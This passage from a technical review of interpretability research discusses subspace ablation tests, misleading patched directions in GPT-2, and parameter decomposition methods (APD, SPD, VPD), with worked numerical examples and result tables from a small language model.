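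Apart from such errors, each figure is a lower bound on what the best map at that level could achieve, so the positive results are more secure than the negative ones. A better search might still find a selective set of neurons in the tanh network.

The index stayed near zero when the tasks were more closely related. DlyDM1 is the same comparison as DM1 but with a delay between the stimuli, and CtxDM1 adds a second set of stimuli that the network must ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, the linear index for either task paired with DM1 was at most 0.052 in the softplus network and 0.002 in the tanh network. Saha and colleagues take this as evidence that a flexible map doesn't create a dissociation between tasks that share their computation.

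However, the index can be zero even when a network has two distinct units. Suppose that DM1 uses a comparison unit, and DlyDM1 uses the same unit plus a memory unit. Removing the comparison unit lowers performance on both tasks by, say, 75 points each, and removing the memory unit lowers only DlyDM1 by 75 points. The index is then 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The index detects units that are exclusive to one task, so it would miss much of the reuse that makes functional units hard to find.

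### Content and style, syntax and semantics

For vision models, Saha and colleagues repainted 100 photographs in each of 100 styles, none of which they had used in training. Each of the 10,000 images had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. They found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block and in the content block. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by that share in the content block. The content ratio is the share of neighbours with the same content in the content block, divided by that share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

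The language model experiments used sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different content. The syntax score is the syntax block's accuracy at finding a sentence with the same structure, minus the semantics block's accuracy on that task, divided by the syntax block's accuracy. If the syntax block succeeds 80% of the time and the semantics block 20%, the score is 0.75. The semantics score works the same way for meaning. The table shows the results for Swin-Base (an image classifier) and GPT-2 XL.

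| Level | Style ratio | Content ratio | Syntax score | Semantics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most other vision models gave similar results, but in the ResNet family even the linear ratios stayed below 1.3. The syntax result may partly reflect shared small words. In the paper's examples, sentences with the same structure often share words such as "through" and "when", and the researchers averaged activity over all the words in each sentence.

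The paper runs causal tests only in recurrent networks. It evaluates the vision and language models by nearest-neighbour retrieval and leaves behavioural tests to future work. The appendices add harder images, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, but the paper tests these by retrieval too. The abstract nevertheless describes content and style, and syntax and semantics, as dissociating under ablation.

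Saha and colleagues also compared the blocks with recordings of brain activity. The style block predicted activity in early visual areas better than the content block did, and the reverse was true in higher areas. This is further evidence that the blocks contain different information, but it doesn't show that the models use them separately. In Saha and colleagues' experiment on motion and colour, for example, the most predictive directions were almost irrelevant to performance. A direct test would remove the content block from an image classifier and check whether the classifier can still distinguish textures but can no longer name objects.

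### Directions that work without being in use

Even a successful intervention might not identify a subspace the network normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons have activity (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first neuron plus 2 times the second plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it seems to come from the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

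The direction (1, 1, 0) does not involve the third neuron. The activity is (2, 0, 2) when x = 2 and (6, 0, 6) when x = 6. If we patch only this direction from the second run into the first, the activity becomes (4, 2, 2). The output is then 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, the same as if we had changed the input to 6, because the patch uses the variation in the first neuron to switch on the second.

Ablation has the same problem. Removing the direction (1, 1, 0) from (2, 0, 2) leaves (1, −1, 2), which gives an output of −2 + 2 = 0. This makes the direction look necessary too, although the third neuron still has its normal value.

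Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 Small on the names task. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as desired when patched. They looked for a direction that records which name comes first, and measured the percentage by which patching it reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. Above 100%, the wrong name leads on average.

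| Patched | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP block slightly helped the model give the right answer, and an earlier circuit study had found no significant role for this block. But the direction found inside it had a substantial effect, and most of that effect depended on a component that the block's output weights map to zero. Such components are easy to find because these weights turn 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, which means they map at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. The search found an even more effective direction after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones.

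The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. However, every direction there is connected to some later component, so the researchers had to count a direction as "disconnected" if it did not affect the name-mover heads. The check therefore relied on already knowing much of the circuit.

A misleading direction can still be useful for changing a model. Makelov and colleagues show that some successful fact edits in GPT-2 XL closely resemble interventions on one direction in an MLP block. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the interventions almost completely failed. Changing a fact by editing a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer stores the fact.

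It is less clear what makes a direction illusory in the three-neuron network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that we can rotate its hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0) takes over the role of the third neuron. We call the third neuron the real route only because we treat neurons as the right coordinates, an assumption we drop when we use subspace methods. The case for calling a direction illusory is stronger in GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix an MLP block with the residual stream, which are separate components with different roles. For a single recurrent layer, the objection is perhaps better understood as a problem of uniqueness, since several subspaces could pass the same ablation test.

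### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

A more general objection is that causal abstraction becomes trivial if we allow any invertible map between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, every network that solves a task then matches every algorithm for that task perfectly. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that for any output, each layer has some activity that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activity and choose new activity that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the explanation credits the network with computation that the map performs.

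They also trained such maps in practice. On the names task, they tested an algorithm whose only variable is the order of the names. Nonlinear maps achieved near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely than the nonlinear maps' accuracy did.

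This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't give a formal reason for preferring them. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task.

### What the controls rule out

The theorem doesn't apply to the maps that Saha and colleagues use, because they are linear and have a limited condition number. These restrictions don't rule out the problem that Makelov and colleagues found, since their misleading direction is one axis of a rotation, and a rotation has the lowest possible condition number. The limit is also sometimes loose in practice, as some of the maps for vision models had condition numbers of around 10,000.

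Testing on held-out data catches maps that have memorised their training examples. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, nonlinear maps trained on one set of names scored poorly on a different set. But the misleading direction in GPT-2 worked on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. A pathway that the model doesn't normally use can respond in the same way to new inputs, so good generalisation doesn't show that the model uses the pathway.

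Saha and colleagues ran several other controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261 in this analysis, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled targets. In Swin-Base, training with shuffled content and style labels brought the ratios close to 1. The method also failed, as it should, to separate a digit image's content from the digit's category, because the content determines the category.

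These results make it unlikely that flexibility alone produces the dissociations. They are weaker evidence against unused pathways, because a misleading direction depends on real information about the task, and shuffling the targets destroys that information. We could adapt Makelov and colleagues' check by removing from each block whatever the network's later computation ignores, then repeating the ablation. We could also start the search from different initial maps and see whether it returns the same subspaces.

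None of the controls uses an untrained network, which would be especially informative for the vision and language models. Even random weights preserve a lot of information about an image's colours and textures, or about which words a sentence contains. If the same training found equally selective blocks in a randomly initialised Swin-Base, the separation would come from the images and the map, not from anything the model had learned. Recurrent networks need a different control, because an untrained one performs at chance and has no accuracy to lose. One option is to freeze random recurrent weights, train only the output weights, and apply the method to any tasks the network can then perform.

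## Splitting the weights themselves into parameter components

A subspace of a layer's activity can carry the information a task needs, but it doesn't show which weights put the information there or which weights use it. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for each input and we can remove the rest in any combination without changing the output. Pieces that the network needs for the same inputs may together form a functional unit.

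### Writing weights as a sum

Suppose a layer multiplies the activity of two neurons by the matrix [3 1; 1 3], where the semicolon separates the rows. We can write this matrix as

[3 1; 1 3] = 2 × [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1]

If the neurons' activity is (1, 1), the full matrix gives (4, 4). The first piece alone gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so only the first piece matters for this input. If the activity is (1, −1), only the second piece matters. All four weights belong to both pieces, so masks over single weights, like those Csordás and colleagues trained, could not separate them.

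Both pieces have rank one, which means that each consists of a direction v that it reads and a direction u that it writes:

piece applied to activity h = u × (v · h)

A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, the piece that reads feature B outputs −0.5 when only feature A is present, and ReLU turns this into zero. Removing all or half of that piece therefore does not change the output in this case. A piece can respond to an input without being needed for it, so we have to judge pieces by their effect on the network's output.

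### From attributions to random ablations

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of components of the same length, so a component can span several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over its layers, one component could contain all the weights involved.

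The criteria for the components are based on the minimum description length principle. The components must add up to the original weights, each input should use as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning low in rank and confined to few layers. The first criterion is stricter than circuit faithfulness, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.

For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output. It keeps only the highest-scoring components, runs the network with their sum as its weights, and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. APD recovered, with small errors, the known mechanisms of three toy networks. One stored features in superposition, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over several layers.

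*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three obstacles to using APD on larger networks. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, the results are good only if researchers guess roughly how many components an input needs, and gradient estimates can be wrong. The paper's method, SPD, uses rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, called subcomponents, which take far less memory. A trained function predicts how much of each subcomponent can be removed on each input, and SPD tests these predictions by removing random amounts. SPD recovered the mechanisms of all the networks used to test APD, and of two harder ones on which APD struggled.

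*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method, L3D, which looks for directions in weight space that reproduce the gradients for individual inputs. These directions don't have to add up to the weights.

Each SPD subcomponent lies in a single matrix, so someone has to group the ones that work together. This was easy only because the toy networks had known mechanisms. SPD also removes subcomponents at random, which rarely tests the most damaging combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), mainly from the interpretability company Goodfire, addresses both problems with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applies it to a whole language model.

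### How VPD works

VPD leaves the original model unchanged. It trains the subcomponents together with a second network that predicts which of them each input needs:

1. Write each weight matrix as W = Σ uvᵀ + Δ, where each uvᵀ is a subcomponent and Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to add up to.
2. Run the original model on a batch of text and feed its internal activity to the second network. For every subcomponent at every position in the text, this network outputs a causal importance g. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that we can remove any amount of it.
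3. Give each subcomponent a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. Δ also gets a mask, with g fixed at 0.
4. Run the model again with every subcomponent multiplied by its mask, and measure how much the output changes.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce this change while keeping the importance values low.

If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. If g is 1, the mask is 1 for any value of r. The second network can therefore force a subcomponent to stay on but not to turn off.

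This restriction matters because the second network is large and has extra information. Its layer sizes imply about 540 million weights, while VPD decomposes only about 28 million. It also takes in the words after the current position, which the original model cannot use. If it could switch off subcomponents without restriction, the selection might do part of the computation, like the complicated maps that Sutter and colleagues warn about.

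The training objective is a weighted sum of five losses. In the table, D is the KL divergence between the original output and the output with masks, and Σ sums over subcomponents. S is one subcomponent's gᵖ summed over all positions in the batch.

| Loss | Formula | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | D for the most damaging r that a search can find | 0.5 | Preserve the output under the worst removals |
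| Random reconstruction | D for random r | 0.5 | Preserve the output under typical removals |
| Importance | Σ gᵖ, averaged over positions | 0.0002 | Use few subcomponents on each input |
| Frequency | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + S), averaged over positions | 0.0001 | Split subcomponents that have several uses |
| Remainder | Average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 | Make the subcomponents add up to the weights |

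The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the sum at first and 0.16 by the end. The importance loss therefore comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use and pushes small values to zero.

### Why removing everything at once is not enough

Suppose that on some input, subcomponent A raises a word's score by 3 and subcomponent B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that tested only joint removal could classify both as unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the score by 3. VPD requires the output to be preserved under every combination of removals, so it has to count both as important.

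Joint removal would also allow a useless decomposition. We could invent one component for each text in the training data that produces the right output for that text, and add one more component to make the sum correct. Each text's component would perfectly reproduce the model's output on that text when all the others are removed, but it would be only an entry in a lookup table. The decomposition fails if some of the others can stay, because they interfere with the output.

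The stricter rule also lets us combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents is enough for prompt 1 whatever else is present, and another set is enough for prompt 2, then the two sets together are enough for both prompts. This is not guaranteed for circuits found with ordinary masks. When Mondorf and colleagues combined two circuits, the result could no longer do a task that one of them did almost perfectly alone.

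The rule doesn't reveal every part that could perform a function. If either of two parts can perform it, marking just one as important satisfies the rule. This also gives a lower importance loss than marking both, so the other part can receive an importance of zero.

VPD needs an adversarial search as well as random removals because random removals would almost never hit on certain combinations that change the output a lot. For example, suppose 100 subcomponents are marked as unimportant, and half of them raise a word's score by 0.1 while half lower it by 0.1, so their effects cancel. Multiplying each by a random number between 0 and 1 typically changes the score by about 0.3, but keeping all those that raise the score and removing all those that lower it changes the score by 5.

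By the same arithmetic, an adversarial test can be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused circuits still add a little interference, which normally cancels out. An unrestricted search could keep only the interference that pushes in one direction, making a good decomposition fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prevent the search from fitting the r values to each text separately. During training, the search carries one set of r values from batch to batch and adjusts them only a few times on each. During evaluation, it starts with new values but must use the same ones for every text in the batch.

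### Why a subcomponent's frequency matters

A rank-one piece can still combine several mechanisms. If eight circuits read different directions v₁ to v₈ but all write the same direction u, their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + … + uv₈ᵀ = u(v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ

which also has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition, which fits 64 circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, so each group can merge into a single subcomponent.

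The importance loss does nothing to separate such a group. Suppose that each of the eight circuits is needed at 10 positions in a batch, with no overlap. One merged subcomponent is needed at 80 positions, and eight separate ones are needed at 10 positions each, so the total is 80 either way. The frequency loss, before averaging over positions, is 80 × log₂(81) = 507 for the merged subcomponent and 80 × log₂(11) = 277 for the eight separate ones together, so splitting the group lowers it.

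Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging in real decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activity pointed strongly along v and the other when it pointed strongly the opposite way. They chose the frequency loss largely because it worked in practice, and they aren't confident it is the best choice.

The frequency loss separates mechanisms less reliably when some inputs use both. Suppose that part c in the four-part example is a rank-one piece containing two mechanisms, one needed for tasks 1 and 2 and the other for tasks 2 and 3. With 100 positions per task, keeping c whole gives an importance total of 300 and a frequency loss of about 2,470, while splitting it gives an importance total of 400 and a frequency loss of about 3,060. Both losses are lower when c is kept whole, so neither favours separating the two mechanisms.

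### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million weights, then decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP blocks. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained "alive", with an average importance above one in a million. An average of 205 were active at each position. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so a standard exact decomposition could need that many rank-one pieces.

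The next table shows the model's prediction loss on new text (lower is better) with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss. All rows except the first leave out Δ.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
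| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The losses are close, but a small difference can represent a lot of learning late in training, when progress slows. The active subcomponents reproduce a model that has had about an eighth of the training. They may capture the original model's common patterns while missing much of what it learned later.

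Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace MLP blocks with learned features. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active pieces, however the pieces were counted. But transcoders are usually trained to reproduce the MLP outputs, while VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, so the researchers trained other transcoders on the final output too.

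VPD's advantage over transcoders depended on the test. Some transcoders were trained on the original model's activity, and others on activity already altered by transcoders in earlier layers. In the setting they were trained for, the best of each kind increased the loss by 0.18 and 0.32 respectively. In the other setting, the increases were between 1.6 and 3.5. VPD's increase was 0.32 to 0.42 in both. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of copying what each MLP block does.

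That seems right, but VPD's training was also more varied, because it masks different matrices at different times. Transcoders trained on a mixture of the two settings might also be more stable. Transcoders trained on one layer at a time did better, with increases of 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

### Attention computations spread over several heads

Most earlier methods for studying attention treat each head as a unit. VPD decomposes the matrices for all the heads in a layer together, so one subcomponent can have weights in several heads. Leaving out a rotation that depends on the distance between two positions, we can write a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

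score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y)

Here x is the residual stream at the current position and y is the one at an earlier position. The vectors u_q and u_k are the parts of the two writing directions that belong to this head. A pair raises the score if the query subcomponent responds to x, the key subcomponent responds to y, and their outputs match.

In the second layer, head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers using ordinary analysis would call it the previous-token head. Using VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair of subcomponents that favours recent tokens in several heads. When they ablated the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query subcomponents had almost no such effect.

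The heads seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, so they aren't copies of one another. We could therefore say that one unit determines where the heads attend, and several others determine what information they carry forward.

The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some connecting words. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. Head 1 takes part in both behaviours, so it has at least two functions. A third behaviour, which links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there", is concentrated in two heads.

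The fact that a subcomponent has weights in several heads is weak evidence of a shared computation, since training does not confine a subcomponent to one head, and the ablation is much better evidence. But the shared query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of positions, which makes it hard to tell whether it is one mechanism or several. A commenter on *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the announcement of VPD on the forum LessWrong, expects the method to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active at every position.

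### Six subcomponents or 150

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find out how it makes this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new importance values for it alone, using random and adversarial masks. This left 150 subcomponents, counting each position separately. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each one directly influences the others.

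One of the two strongest routes to "her" starts with subcomponents in the first MLP block that respond to "princess". The last attention layer then carries this information to the position of "lost". Removing the attention output subcomponent on this route makes "his" the model's top prediction. The other route detects the verb and raises the scores of pronouns.

When they repeated the search without random or adversarial masks, only six subcomponents remained, almost exactly those on the two strongest routes. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. But under adversarial masks, which could bring back some of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the routes that favour other words. The 150 subcomponents did much better under adversarial masks, giving "her" a probability of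 0.443, but this was still below the original.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that much earlier circuit research has the same weakness, because it tests circuits with everything else removed in one fixed way. This is a fair criticism of any claim that such a circuit is the whole mechanism. But the 150 subcomponents may not all belong to the unit for choosing "her", since some may be there only to cancel one another, like A and B in the earlier example. The six are a reasonable answer if we want to know what favours "her", and the 150 are a better one if we plan to change other parts of the model and want the prediction to stay the same.

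For "The prince lost his crown", the search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also among the 150 for the princess at the same positions (a Jaccard overlap of 0.44). The route from the verb appears in both sets, but the one that carries "female" appears only in the princess set. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model answered "his". They take this as a sign that the model defaults to "his" unless it has information to the contrary.

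### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent has a single function, we should be able to change that function without affecting others. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They chose a subcomponent in the third MLP block that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that strongly raises the score of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

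The edit worked, but ordinary training often did better. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects at the same level of success, both near the emoticons and in other text. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it, so the result shows that some subcomponents are specific enough to edit by hand, but not how common such subcomponents are.

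### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism usually needs several matrices, so a subcomponent is often only a fragment of one. To decide which fragments belong together, Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grouping with the shortest description:

cost = Σ s × (log₂ k + α × r)

The sum runs over groups. For each group, s is the number of positions where at least one of its subcomponents is important, and r is the number of subcomponents in it. There are k groups in total, so identifying the one in use takes log₂ k bits. The researcher chooses α, which sets the weight given to describing a group's contents.

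The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group. It repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random but strongly favouring the merges that most reduce the objective function, until only one group is left. It then goes back to the point where further merging stopped reducing the objective function.

The four-part example shows how much depends on α. Suppose that VPD has managed to split part c into c₁, which tasks 1 and 2 need, and c₂, which tasks 2 and 3 need. Parts a, b and d are one subcomponent each. Subcomponents that always occur together merge first, which gives the groups {a, b, c₁} and {c₂, d}. If there are about 10,000 groups in all, log₂ k is 13.3. With one position for each task, the costs are:

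- Two groups: 2 × (13.3 + 3α) + 2 × (13.3 + 2α) = 53.2 + 10α
- One group: 3 × (13.3 + 5α) = 39.9 + 15α

If α is 1, one group gives a lower score than two (54.9 against 63.2), so we count one functional unit. If α is 5, two groups give the lower score (103.2 against 114.9), so we count two, even though the weights and importance values are the same. The count also depends on the mix of texts. If task 2 were ten times rarer, two groups would give the lower score even with α at 1.

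Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because they found most subcomponents easy to interpret individually. They didn't tune α carefully. One group they used combines a subcomponent from the second attention layer with two from the third, all of which respond mainly to opening angle brackets. The method considers only subcomponents that are important at the same position, so it can miss mechanisms that span positions. For example, an induction head may use its query at one position and its key at another.

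In most of their analyses, the unit is a rank-one piece of a single matrix. This is convenient, but the researchers imposed the rank limit. A mechanism that needs two directions in one matrix will appear as at least two subcomponents, and only the grouping step could recombine them.

### How far the decomposition holds up

The requirement that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination is the main argument for VPD, and the decomposition only partly meets it. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it by letting the adversarial search run for longer and longer:

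| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the search had found removals that made the model worse than uniform guessing, even though every removed subcomponent was supposed to be at least partly dispensable.

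Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness is too much to ask because unused circuits interfere with each other. They suggest asking whether a decomposition survives the removals that people are likely to make. This is sensible for someone planning a particular edit, who can test that edit directly. But the search had to use the same r values for all 128 texts in the batch, to keep it from exploiting quirks of individual texts. The failures are therefore more likely to reflect real defects, and the researchers expect that much greater robustness is possible.

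VPD finds a similar number of subcomponents when the number allowed changes. In runs that allowed between half and four times as many as the main run, 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. The number of transcoder features, by contrast, grew with the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep splitting its subcomponents the way dictionary features split.

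The subcomponents themselves are less stable across random seeds. For each one, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar subcomponent in a run with a different seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders with the usual training scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type, but those trained on the final output scored only 0.44 or 0.35. When rank-one subcomponents had to match in both directions at once, VPD's average was 0.28. Grouping the subcomponents raised it only to 0.32.

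Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition and suggest that there may be a space of equally good ones. The low similarity is compatible with this, but also with training that doesn't reliably find the best solution. We could learn more by checking whether components from different seeds span the same larger subspaces of the weights, as the unstable features of sparse autoencoders partly do, and whether they show the same tasks sharing a mechanism.

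VPD's results also come from a very small model. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues put the largest demonstrations of parameter decomposition at about 100 million weights, one to three orders of magnitude fewer than in the Gemma 2 models, which have public feature dictionaries. The second network alone is many times larger than the weights it helps to decompose, so scaling the method could take a lot of compute. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a computation is. They use the rank limit and the frequency loss as substitutes, and other substitutes might divide the weights differently.

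The researchers who developed VPD ran all of these tests, and Shi and colleagues cite the same results. An independent group could start by testing VPD on the networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to compute two sums. If VPD can identify functional units, it should find two adders in the ordinary network and one in the version where both sums share hidden layers, without any information about which inputs belong to which sum.
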